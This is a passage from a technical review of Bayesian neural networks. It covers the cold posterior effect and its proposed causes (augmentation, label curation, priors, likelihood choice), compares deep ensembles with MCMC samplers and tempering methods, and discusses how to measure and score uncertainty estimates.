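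Cooling to $T = 0.01$ has the same effect as counting every training example 100 times and dividing the variance of the Gaussian prior by 100. Some researchers cool only the likelihood. With a Gaussian prior the two versions are interchangeable, because cooling everything at prior variance $s^2$ gives the same distribution as cooling only the likelihood at prior variance $Ts^2$. This equivalence fails for heavy-tailed priors, because full cooling also makes their tails lighter. For example, full cooling to $T = 0.1$ raises a Cauchy prior density to the power 10, which gives a Student-t density with 19 degrees of freedom, close to a Gaussian.

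Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that used mini-batch samplers on deep networks at $T < 1$. One did so because of a programming mistake, and another did so unintentionally, at about $T = 0.0045$. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T = 1$.

### Is the sampler to blame?

Wenzel and colleagues checked temperatures and compared their sampler with HMC on small networks. They also varied the batch size for the ResNet-20 from 32 to 256, and temperatures below 1 were best at every batch size they tried. In case 27 networks were too few, they extrapolated to an infinitely large ensemble, and $T = 1$ still did worse.

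Izmailov and colleagues reached a different result with full-batch HMC. On the film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log probability of the temperatures they tried, and it beat ordinary training and a deep ensemble. Colder posteriors were slightly better only on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

However, this comparison changes the prior as well as the sampler, since the HMC runs used a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1. By the conversion above, Wenzel's best temperatures are equivalent to cooling the likelihood alone with a prior variance between 0.01 and 0.2, a range that includes 1/40. Cooling may therefore have helped partly by narrowing a prior that was too wide. But Izmailov and colleagues found that a broad range of prior variances worked well. Running both samplers with both priors would separate the effect of the sampler from that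 of the prior.

Bad sampling can't be the only reason cold posteriors do better. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) points to Gaussian process regression, a model of functions whose posterior has an exact formula. Cold posteriors can do better there too if the model overestimates the noise. For example, if the true noise variance is 1 and the model assumes 4, cooling the likelihood to $T = 1/4$ corrects it.

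### Altered copies of the training images

The ResNet-20 experiments used data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops each picture each time it is fed to the network. When Izmailov and colleagues turned augmentation off in Wenzel's code, the cold posterior effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the effect depended on augmentation, because they changed nothing else, including the mini-batch sampler.

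Data augmentation can weaken the likelihood. If a picture has eight versions, the program in effect averages their log probabilities, so each version counts as one eighth of an example. Eight independent pictures would each count as a full example. The augmented versions are not independent, so the right weight lies between the two. If the eight versions carry as much information as three separate pictures, the appropriate temperature for the likelihood is 1/3. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) proves in simplified settings that the temperature mimics an effective sample size in this way. The strength of the effect also depends on how little flips and crops already change the network's output.

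Data augmentation can trigger the cold posterior effect, but the invalid likelihood formula is not enough to explain it. If it were, using a correct likelihood for augmented data should allow a return to $T = 1$. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, tried several principled likelihoods, including one that averages the network's predictions over the altered copies, and the effect persisted.

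### Labels that are cleaner than the model expects

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, starts from how people build image datasets. Suppose $S$ people label each picture, and the curators keep the picture only if all $S$ agree. If the network gives probability $p$ to one person choosing the label, the probability that all of them choose it is $p^S$. This is the ordinary likelihood cooled to $T = 1/S$.

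He tested this on Galaxy Zoo, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. As the temperature fell, the test error changed by a factor of about three on the galaxies the volunteers agreed on most, but by only about 20% on randomly chosen ones. Adding wrong labels to a dataset made the effect disappear and eventually reverse.

Another test used CIFAR-10 pictures with about 50 human labels each. The effect was strong with one label per picture and almost vanished with all 50. Fifty labels that mostly agree multiply the log-likelihood by about 50, which is nearly what cooling to $T = 0.02$ does. The effect would therefore vanish under any explanation in which the original likelihood was too weak, so the test doesn't distinguish between those explanations.

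Noci and colleagues produced the effect by curating artificial data, but did not find it in a real curated dataset. Curation is therefore a possible cause, though probably not a general one.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, make a broader argument about the likelihood. In regression the user can state how noisy the measurements are, but the usual likelihood for classification has no such setting. Imagine that all sets of class probabilities for a training picture are equally plausible beforehand. After one label at temperature $T$, the expected probability of that label among $C$ classes is

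$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}.$$

With ten classes and a uniform prior over class probabilities, the posterior mean probability of a label observed once is 18% at $T = 1$ and 92% at $T = 0.01$. A real network's prior is not uniform over class probabilities, so these figures are only a guide. But benchmark labels are nearly always right, and cooling accounts for this by giving each label more weight.

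Kapoor and colleagues replaced the usual likelihood with one that lets the user set the amount of label noise. With this likelihood, sampling at $T = 1$ matched or beat cold posteriors, even with augmentation. That supports their diagnosis, though the noise setting has much the same effect as the temperature, and the user still has to choose it.

### How much the prior matters

A Gaussian prior on the weights can favor implausible image classifiers. Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20s at random from their prior and found that a typical one assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. However, their standard CIFAR-10 setup included data augmentation, which was enough to cause the effect by itself, so this experiment is weak evidence about the prior.

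Noci and colleagues devised a better test of whether a bad prior or data curation causes the cold posterior effect. The log-likelihood grows with the number of examples and the log prior does not, so the prior matters most when data are few. A bad prior should therefore produce a stronger effect on small random subsets, whereas curation should give the same best temperature at every size. They kept the number of gradient updates fixed across sizes and found that the effect was strongly linked to the prior. They concluded that curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone.

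*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* reported that heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect in fully connected networks and improved their predictions. Kapoor and colleagues object that the effect on FashionMNIST in that study was only about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy to begin with. When Izmailov and colleagues used HMC on the film reviews, the family of the prior made little difference to accuracy, which was 86.6% for a Gaussian prior, 86.3% for a mixture of Gaussians and 86.9% for the heavier-tailed logistic prior.

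*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It combined four families of prior with seven approximate inference methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The size of the cold posterior effect again depended little on the prior family, but it depended strongly on the method. The effect was pronounced for mean-field variational inference, which treats every weight as an independent Gaussian, and weak for methods that train several networks while pushing them apart.

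So a crude approximation to the posterior can create a cold posterior effect even without data augmentation. None of the seven methods is a Markov chain sampler, and Cheng and colleagues kept each prior's width fixed, so their results don't show that the prior's family would be unimportant for an accurate sampler, or that its width is unimportant.

### Where the explanations stand

Sommer and Rügamer now attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and consider the simple Gaussian prior well suited to neural networks. The evidence for their first claim is good for the original image experiment but weaker in general, since Noci and colleagues produced the effect without augmentation. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that nobody has completely explained the effect.

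The cold posterior effect also appears outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested networks that learn to play small video games by estimating the value of each action. Across 50 random seeds at five temperatures, networks sampled from colder posteriors clearly played better. Human labelling can't be the cause there, because the rewards come from the game.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives a more general condition for the cold posterior effect. A wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior at $T = 1$ underfits the data. This condition covers weakened likelihoods, overestimated label noise and overly strong priors. It also explains why noisy labels can reverse the effect, since fitting them closely does harm. But it does not tell a user which of these causes is present.

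### A tuned temperature or the Bayesian one

Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature on validation data before putting much effort into the prior. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* proposes choosing it from the data during the sampler's warm-up, which avoids a full sampling run at every candidate value. Kapoor and colleagues see no cause for alarm if the best temperature is not 1, since every realistic model is wrong to some degree.

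The usual objection is that only $T = 1$ gives the posterior for the stated prior and likelihood. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* replies that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood. For a classifier that gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, one can write the cooled likelihood of the label $y$ as

$$p_y^{1/T} = \frac{p_y^{1/T}}{\sum_c p_c^{1/T}} \times \sum_c p_c^{1/T}.$$

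The first factor is a proper likelihood with sharper probabilities than before. The second does not depend on the label, so we can treat it as part of the prior. For ten classes at $T = 0.1$, it equals 1 if the network is certain and one billionth if the network gives all classes equal probability. The new prior therefore strongly favours networks that are confident about the training images, whichever class they predict. In Aitchison's model, the second factor with $S$ in place of $1/T$ is the probability that the labellers agree.

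This answers the objection in principle, but the new prior depends on the training images, and few people would have chosen it on purpose. To be consistent, a user would also have to predict with the sharpened probabilities, whereas experiments on cold posteriors normally use the original ones.

A more practical difficulty is that a tuned temperature also compensates for errors in the sampler. In the earlier example, mini-batch noise raised the temperature of SGHMC by 0.5. If the best predictions came at a true temperature of 1, tuning would select a setting of 0.5, and the user would see a cold posterior effect caused entirely by the sampler. The tuned value could change with the step size or batch size. It can also depend on the goal. Izmailov and colleagues found that $T = 1$ was best for ordinary film reviews, but that cooling made HMC's predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images significantly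 more robust.

Tuning the temperature is reasonable when only good predictions matter and there is enough held-out data. For uncertainty estimates, a posterior temperature of 1 with a proper prior is the better starting point, because anyone can then see which assumptions produced the spread. If a colder posterior performs much better on held-out data, the first things to check are the noise assumed in the likelihood, the weight given to augmented copies and the width of the prior.

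## One long trajectory or many separate starts

After the user chooses a prior and a temperature, the sampler still has to cover the distribution they define. A network's loss surface has many separate regions of good weights, far more than any run can visit. One long run might move between regions, while runs started from different random weights usually begin in different ones. A deep ensemble uses only separate starts and keeps one optimised network from each.

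### Why a few separately trained networks do so well

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method under the name "deep ensembles" in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017). Their original version included adversarial training, which *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) treats as optional.

Each network in a deep ensemble trains with standard software and settings, and the runs don't need to communicate, so they can go on separate machines. The user doesn't have to tune a thermostat or show that a sampler has converged. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) argues that the separate runs explore different regions and so approximate the diversity of true posterior samples. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), this can make deep ensembles better than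 methods that fit one simple Gaussian to the posterior.

Averaging even a few networks helps a lot. If their errors were independent, averaging five would remove 80% of the variance and ten would remove 90%. Real networks share some errors because they share the training data, so the error levels off at a higher value. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, found that predictions on images, film reviews and molecules improved significantly as ensembles grew towards 20 networks.

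### What a deep ensemble leaves out

*Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* lists three weaknesses of ensembles trained from separate starts. Different starts may lead to the same region, the regions may differ greatly in posterior probability, and the ensemble ignores the other good networks around each solution.

Jordahn and colleagues tested whether adding those nearby networks helps. They trained each type of network from 30 random starts and fitted a small distribution around each result. One method, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent visits at a constant learning rate. Others fit a distribution to the last layer only. They ranked five methods by the log probability each assigned to test data, with 1 as the best rank.

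With a single start, SWAG had the best average rank, 1.4, and the plain optimised network had the worst, 4.6. With 20 starts, the plain deep ensemble was best at 2.2, and SWAG fell to 3.1. The added networks helped on unfamiliar kinds of data but often worsened predictions on familiar data.

This is good evidence that local variation matters less when there are many starts, but it comes from fitted distributions, which can produce networks whose loss is too high. MILE instead samples around each trained network with microcanonical dynamics, and it improved on the deep ensembles it started from.

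### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) analyze deep ensembles in the limit of long training with small steps. They prove that if the loss has separate minima, the probability that a network ends at a given minimum equals the share of random starts that lead there. If a broad valley contains 90% of the posterior probability but attracts only 30% of the starts, the ensemble will give it a weight of about 30%, however many networks the user trains. Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

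Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by letting the data choose the prior. Their argument has three steps:

1. Choose the prior that gives the observed data the highest probability, averaged over the prior. No average can exceed the maximum, so the best prior puts all its probability on weights that maximise the likelihood.
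2. All those weights have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior.
3. If every trained network maximises the likelihood, the ensemble's average is an exact average over such a posterior.

The proof requires an unrestricted prior and a likelihood that reaches its maximum. A prior concentrated on one optimal network satisfies the same conditions, so the theorem equally justifies using a single network and cannot explain why ten predict better than one.

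*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) identifies a case in which a deep ensemble's distribution matches the posterior under an ordinary Gaussian prior. If a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has exactly the size needed to represent the truth, then with unlimited data the posterior shrinks to one set of weights and the equivalent sets obtained by reordering the hidden units, and a deep ensemble approaches the same distribution. But all the networks then make identical predictions, so there is no need for an ensemble. The result therefore gives little support to deep ensembles in practice, where datasets are finite.

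Wild and colleagues also tried to fix the target distribution. They added Langevin noise to each network's training and kept only the end point of each run, which would follow the intended distribution if the run were long enough. On eight regression datasets, however, the noisy ensemble had a better average test loss than the plain one on four and a worse one on the other four. They attribute this to each run settling near one minimum and almost never leaving it. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 runs, the noisy and plain versions ended in the same minima, and 16 of the runs ended in a minimum that no other run reached.

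### Why successive samples are alike

A sampler that stays near one minimum still produces thousands of weight settings, but each is a small change to the one before. The autocorrelation $\rho(k)$ measures the resemblance between samples $k$ steps apart, from 1 for perfect correlation to 0 for none. For $n$ samples, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^\infty \rho(k)}.$$

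The effective sample size of $N$ correlated samples, $N / \left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \rho(k)\right)$, is the number of independent samples that would estimate an average equally well. Here $\rho(k)$ is the correlation between samples $k$ steps apart. If $\rho(k) = 0.99^k$, the denominator is 199, so 4,000 samples are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

Keeping only every hundredth sample leaves 40, with a correlation of 0.37 between neighbours. These are worth about as much as 19 independent samples, so the user loses little accuracy, and each prediction needs 99% fewer network evaluations. Sommer and Rügamer object to thinning because it discards information, but it discards little when the samples are this similar.

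The effective sample size depends on what the user is averaging, because some predictions change faster than others along a trajectory. It can also be badly misleading, because a run trapped in one region may have a large effective sample size for that region, and its autocorrelations contain no information about the regions it missed. Sommer and Rügamer argue that sequential exploration gets less efficient in high dimensions because autocorrelation increases, so they recommend parallel runs.

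### How far simmering's runs can travel

Temperature and simulated time limit how far the weights could have moved in the experiments of Babayan and colleagues. With unit masses, a thermostat at temperature $T$ keeps the root-mean-square speed of the weights at about $\sqrt T$. Their root-mean-square displacement over a time $t$ therefore cannot exceed about $t\sqrt T$, where $t$ is the number of iterations multiplied by the step size.

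For the noisy sine, the program collected networks for 3,000 × 0.002 = 6 units of time at a typical speed of 0.22, so the limit on how far each weight could move is about 1.3. The table gives the same calculation for all eight experiments, counting only the time in which the program could collect networks.

| Experiment | $T$ | Collection time | Typical speed | Largest typical displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
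| Noisy sine | 0.05 | 6 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 8 | 0.032 | 0.25 |
| Higgs | 0.0001 | 24 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Iris, from Adam | 0.1 | 14 | 0.32 | 4.4 |
| Iris, each random start | 0.002 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Car mileage, horsepower, from Adam | 0.4 | 6 | 0.63 | 3.8 |
| Car mileage, six features, from Adam | 0.5 | 12 | 0.71 | 8.5 |
| Car mileage, horsepower, random start | 1 | 78 | 1 | 78 |

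The real displacement is smaller because the loss keeps pushing the weights back. In a direction of curvature 1, the sine network's weights would have a standard deviation of 0.22, so two networks from distant parts of the run would typically differ by 0.32, not 1.3. At a curvature of 100, they would differ by 0.03. The weights can come close to the limit only in nearly flat directions.

The limits of 1.3 and 0.25 are about four and three times the distance between two random starts. In the layer connecting the sine network's two sets of 20 hidden units, the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.22, so two starts differ by about 0.32 per weight. In the largest layer of a standard LeNet-5, two starts differ by about 0.09 per weight.

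If solutions are at least as far apart as random starts, these runs could have visited at most a few distinct solutions, even by moving straight from one to the next. Nothing steers a thermostatted run along such a direct route, so each of these ensembles probably describes the surroundings of one trained network, though the calculation does not prove this. For the last car-mileage run, the limit is 78, which is too high to indicate whether the run stayed near one solution.

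The Iris classifier trained from random weights did not depend on a single trajectory, because its votes came from 36 starts.

### Distance without a change in predictions

Distance in weight space is an imperfect measure of how much networks' predictions differ, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions. A single trajectory can therefore miss the reordered copies of a network without losing any variety in predictions, so sampling with one run is much easier than the number of minima suggests.

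Rügamer describes a less familiar symmetry in networks with more hidden units than they need. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and a spare unit has both weights at 0. If all four weights become about 0.71, each unit produces half the original output. The two units can also swap weights completely. The network's output stays the same throughout, and so does the sum of squared weights, at 2, so a Gaussian prior gives all these settings the same density.

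In general, both weights can equal $\sqrt c$ in the first unit and $\sqrt{1-c}$ in the second, for any $c$ between 0 and 1. A sampler can move from one end of this curve to the other, a straight-line distance of 2, without changing the network's predictions. Even unlimited data would not narrow the posterior along the curve.

A large displacement, like the one possible in the last car-mileage run, therefore doesn't prove that an ensemble is varied. Comparing the networks' predictions is a better test. For MNIST, one could count the test digits on which the first and last networks of a run disagree, then do the same for two separately trained networks. If the first count were much smaller, separate starts would be giving more varied predictions than the single run.

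### Raising the step size in cycles

Several methods try to make one run move between regions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, use a step size that starts large, shrinks as the run settles, and then jumps back up. In a cycle of $K$ steps, a typical schedule is

$$h_k = \frac{h_0}{2}\Big[1 + \cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\Big].$$

Large steps help the weights leave a region, partly because mini-batch noise raises the temperature of SGLD to about $T + h\sigma^2/2$, which grows with the step size $h$. With $T = 1$ and $\sigma = 10$, a step of 0.2 gives a temperature of 11, while a step of 0.001 gives 1.05.

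A cyclical step size improved only slightly on a constant one in the CIFAR-10 comparison with HMC. Cyclical SGLD did well against pSMILE, but those runs began from eight trained networks, so they don't show that one run can find eight regions. The method also shares a weakness with deep ensembles, because each cycle usually contributes the same number of networks regardless of how much posterior probability its region contains.

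### Swapping between temperatures

Parallel tempering runs several copies of the network at different temperatures. The hot copies cross barriers easily, and the program occasionally proposes that two copies exchange weights. If copies at $T_1$ and $T_2$ have energies $U_1$ and $U_2$, it accepts with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\; \exp\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_2}\Big)(U_1 - U_2)\Big]\Big).$$

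This rule preserves the correct distribution at every temperature. The coldest copy can therefore receive weights from a new region without crossing the barrier itself. At $T = 10$, a barrier of height 20 lowers the probability density by a factor of only about 7, compared with about 500 million at $T = 1$.

This is hard to scale to large networks because it needs many copies. With a million quadratic directions, two temperatures must be within about 0.14% of each other for their energies to overlap enough that about half the swaps succeed. Covering the range from 1 to 10 would take about 1,600 copies. Mini-batches also make swaps harder, because the swap rule needs accurate energy differences. Deng, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless applied the idea to deep networks in *Non-reversible parallel tempering for deep posterior approximation* (2023), which Sommer and Rügamer cite among the evidence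 for parallel exploration.

### Letting the temperature move with the weights

In *Thermostat-assisted continuously-tempered Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian learning*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2017) use one copy whose temperature changes during the run. They add a variable $\xi$ with its own momentum and multiply the potential energy by a positive function $g(\xi)$, which gives the weights an effective temperature of $T/g(\xi)$. As $\xi$ moves, the weights heat up, cross barriers and cool again. At $T = 1$, the program keeps only the networks sampled when $g(\xi) = 1$.

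Without a correction, $\xi$ would tend to get stuck, because $U$ is large and pushes it towards values where $g$ is small. The program keeps a running average of the force on $\xi$ in each part of its range and subtracts that average. Nosé–Hoover thermostats compensate for the mini-batch noise, with one friction variable for all the weights and another for $\xi$.

On a one-dimensional distribution with three peaks and noisy gradients, the full method found all three. The sampler stayed trapped without tempering, and the noise spread its samples too widely without thermostats. Yet the full method's effective sample size was only 21,096 out of 100,000, about half that of SGNHT. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the interaction between $\xi$ and the weights. Another likely reason is that samples from a run confined to one peak quickly become uncorrelated, so the run can have a high effective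 sample size even though it misses the other peaks.

They then ran each method for 1,000 passes through three sets of pictures. The table shows test accuracy.

| Method | EMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 83.39% | 88.84% | 69.53% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 83.95% | 88.66% | 64.25% |
| SGHMC | 84.53% | 90.25% | 76.44% |
| SGNHT | 84.48% | 90.18% | 76.60% |
| Continuous tempering | 84.85% | 90.84% | 78.93% |

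The gain of 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points over the better of the other two samplers is useful evidence for tempering. The comparison with Adam and gradient descent is much less fair, because each sampler averages many networks while each optimiser produces only one. Adam also seems to have overfitted CIFAR-10, since its accuracy rose to 72.39% when the experimenters shuffled 20% of the training labels before each pass. A deep ensemble of networks whose training stopped earlier would have been a stronger baseline.

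### Sampling a whole trajectory at once

In Mair, Rose and Garrahan (2023), in *Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling*, the ensemble is itself a trajectory, and the method samples whole trajectories. A sequence of $K$ networks has the probability

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_K) \propto p(w_1)\,\exp\Big[-s\sum_{t=1}^K L(w_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{K-1}\frac{|w_{t+1}-w_t|^2}{2d^2}\Big].$$

The first sum favours low total loss, and the second keeps neighbours similar. If $d$ is very large, the networks are independent and each has a loss temperature of $1/s$. If $d$ is close to zero, they are all the same network at a temperature of $1/(sK)$. Reducing $d$ therefore lowers the loss but makes the networks less varied.

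Sequences of networks with low total loss are extremely rare among random walks, so Mair and colleagues use transition path sampling, a technique for rare events in physics. Each step changes part of the current sequence, computes the resulting change $\Delta$ in total loss, and accepts the new sequence with probability $\min(1, e^{-s\Delta})$, without computing any gradients. The proposed sequence usually replaces one network with the midpoint of its two neighbours plus Gaussian noise.

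With 2,048 MNIST digits, 32 networks, $s = 50$ and $d = 0.05$, training accuracy reached 100%. Mair and colleagues do not report accuracy on new digits or compare the result with a deep ensemble. A free random walk with these settings would move each weight by only about 0.28 from the first network to the last, so the networks may be similar to one another. The acceptance rate falls exponentially as networks grow, and Mair and colleagues expect the method to suit ensembles of small networks best.

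### Equal training and equal prediction

Whether to add starts or lengthen runs depends on which computation is scarce. For a given input, let $V_b$ be the variance in predictions between regions and $V_w$ the variance within a region. With $K$ random starts and $m$ effectively independent networks from each, the variance of the ensemble's average is

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(V_b + \frac{V_w}{m}\Big).$$

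This treats each network as a fair draw from its region and ignores any error in how often the starts reach each region. Suppose that $V_b = V_w = 1$, that training takes 200 passes through the data, and that each further independent network takes 10. With 2,000 passes, the choices are:

| Plan | Networks per prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One start, one long run | 181 | 1.01 |
| Eight starts, five networks each | 40 | 0.15 |
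| Ten starts, one network each | 10 | 0.20 |

Short runs from several starts make the best use of the training budget in this example. But if the user can run only a fixed number of networks per prediction, by the formula it is better to take each from a separate start. One long run is a good choice only when networks from different regions make nearly the same predictions, or when the run moves between regions.

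Few published comparisons hold computation equal for both training and prediction. Sommer and Rügamer's aerofoil test is fair to the deep ensemble on training time, but the sampler used 1,000 networks for prediction and the ensemble used 35. The larger pSMILE tests gave the sampler more computation for both training and prediction. Jordahn and colleagues used 200 samples per prediction for the ensembles with added local variation and at most 20 networks for the plain ensembles. The plain ensembles' better results on familiar data are more convincing because they used less computation.

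An easy next experiment would be to thin the aerofoil run to 35 networks and compare them with the 35 separately trained ones. If the thinned run still matched the deep ensemble, its advantage would hold for prediction as well as training, at least on that problem.

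## What the spread of predictions says about uncertainty

The user of an ensemble has to turn the spread of the networks' predictions into a statement about uncertainty. The formulas are short and exact, but whether the result is trustworthy depends on the networks, the assumed noise and how the user interprets the numbers.

### Noise and disagreement

In regression, suppose that network $s$ predicts a mean $\mu_s$ and a noise variance $\sigma_s^2$ for some input. The ensemble's averaged prediction then has the variance

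$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S \sigma_s^2 \;+\; \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S (\mu_s - \bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first term is the average noise variance, the aleatoric part. The second is the variance of the networks' predictions, the epistemic part. A network trained on squared error predicts only a mean, so the user has to estimate the noise separately, for example from errors on held-out data.

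Classification uses the entropy of a list of class probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. It is zero for a certain prediction and $\ln C$ when all $C$ classes are equally likely. For an ensemble with the averaged prediction $\bar p$,

$$H(\bar p) = \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S H(p_s) + I.$$

The average entropy is the aleatoric part. The remainder $I$, the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network, measures the epistemic part. It is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities, and it cannot exceed $\ln S$.

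Suppose two ensembles both give an average probability of 0.5 that a picture shows a cat. The total entropy is 0.69 in both. In the first, every network predicts 0.5, so the average entropy is also 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. In the second, half the networks predict 0.99 and the other half 0.01, so each network has an entropy of 0.06 and the mutual information is about 0.64.

Mutual information is a poor guide to disagreement about rare events. If half the networks give a disease a probability of 0.001 and the other half 0.05, the two halves disagree by a factor of 50, which could decide whether a doctor orders a test. Yet the mutual information is only 0.016. When small probabilities matter, it helps to look at the individual predictions as well.

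### Misreading votes and curves

Many ensembles count one vote from each network for its most probable class, which discards the probabilities. If every network gives a cat a probability of 0.51, the vote is unanimous, although each prediction is almost even. If half the networks give 0.51 and half give 0.49, the mutual information is only 0.0002, but the vote splits evenly, just as it does for 0.99 and 0.01.

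Babayan and colleagues use vote shares in their map of the Iris species, where bright colours mark regions of "confident ensemble prediction". With three species, a species can get every network's vote even if each network gives it a probability barely above one third. So the bright regions show where the networks choose the same species, not how probable that species is. Averaging the networks' probabilities instead would fix this with almost no extra computation.

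A band of fitted curves may describe well where the true curve lies, but it is a mistake to use it as a range for the next measurement, because it leaves out measurement noise. Suppose the curves in an ensemble have a standard deviation of 0.03 at some input, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A 95% band of curves extends 0.06 either side of the average. The difference between a new measurement and that average has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.104$, so the band contains only about 43% of new measurements. A 95% prediction interval would have to extend 0.20 either side.

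For noisy targets, the simmering preprint's formula for the predictive variance correctly adds the noise variance to the variance of the curves. But its charts of fuel economy against horsepower show only the curves and the distribution of their values, which the preprint calls prediction uncertainty.

We can roughly estimate the gap from that network's output layer, which has 11 weights. At $T = 1$ each weight adds 0.5 to the mean squared error once the run has settled, so the output layer alone gives the curves a typical spread of $\sqrt{5.5} \approx 2.3$ miles per gallon. If cars of equal horsepower differ by 4 miles per gallon and the average curve is about right, a 95% band of curves would contain about 75% of new cars. Raising the temperature to about 3 would widen the band until it contained 95%, but only by exaggerating the disagreement among the curves to make up for the noise the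 band leaves out.

### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

The log pointwise predictive density (LPPD) scores the whole predicted distribution. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the negative log density of an observation $y$ is

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

The true distribution gets the best score on average, and overconfidence worsens the score more than excessive caution does. If the true standard deviation of the errors is 1, reporting 0.5 worsens the average score by 0.81, while reporting 2 worsens it by 0.32.

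In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. In regression, the corresponding test is coverage, the share of new observations that fall inside, say, the 90% intervals. Coverage should be reported with interval width, because a model could achieve perfect coverage with uninformative predictions by giving every observation the same very wide interval.

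Researchers often use the AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so it does not test whether their sizes are right.

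These measures can contradict each other badly. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compares a deep ensemble of five small networks with two variational methods for predicting the energies of titanium dioxide structures. Variational methods fit a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling it. The table gives the results with a fifth of the data, and lower is better in every column. The calibration error compares stated and actual coverage over all confidence levels.

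| Method | Average absolute error (meV per atom) | Calibration error | Negative log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 35 | 0.20 | −3.3 |
| Variational, independent Gaussians | 54 | 0.27 | −0.5 |
| Variational, radial | 77 | 0.05 | 58 |

The radial method has the best calibration but by far the worst log density. Farris and colleagues attribute the poor log density to large outliers with very low predicted uncertainty. If 1% of the structures had errors of 110 predicted standard deviations, they alone would add about 60 to the average negative log density but hardly change the coverage, even though a single such error could ruin a simulation run.

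*Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) uses the continuous ranked probability score as its main measure, which also scores the whole distribution. For large errors, this score grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square, so a few outliers dominate it less. The pSMILE regression tests reported log density and root-mean-square error, but neither measures whether a 90% interval contains 90% of new observations.

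### Simulating water with an uncertain force

Networks that predict the forces between atoms are a demanding test of uncertainty estimates, because a simulation can reach arrangements of atoms that are not in the training data. *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials* (Thaler, Doehner and Zavadlav, 2022) compares deep ensembles with preconditioned SGLD.

The first test used a problem small enough for NUTS. A network with 64 hidden units learned the energy of two particles from 100 examples covering a narrow range of distances. Every method fitted that range well. Outside it, a single SGLD run was highly overconfident, while ten SGLD runs, ten NUTS runs and a deep ensemble of ten networks all gave uncertainty bands that included the true energy over a wide range. Compared with NUTS, the deep ensemble underestimated uncertainty at short distances and the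 ten SGLD runs overestimated it at medium ones. A single NUTS run also stayed near one solution, so better sampling within a run did not remove the need for runs from separate starting points.

The next test used 100 snapshots of 1,000 water molecules, with each molecule reduced to one particle. The deep ensemble had eight networks, each trained for 100 passes through the data. The SGLD ensemble had 40 networks, drawn from eight runs of 10,000 passes each, excluding one run that produced poor forces. Sampling took about 100 times as many passes and gave a slightly larger force error, 136.6 against 135.8 kJ/(mol nm).

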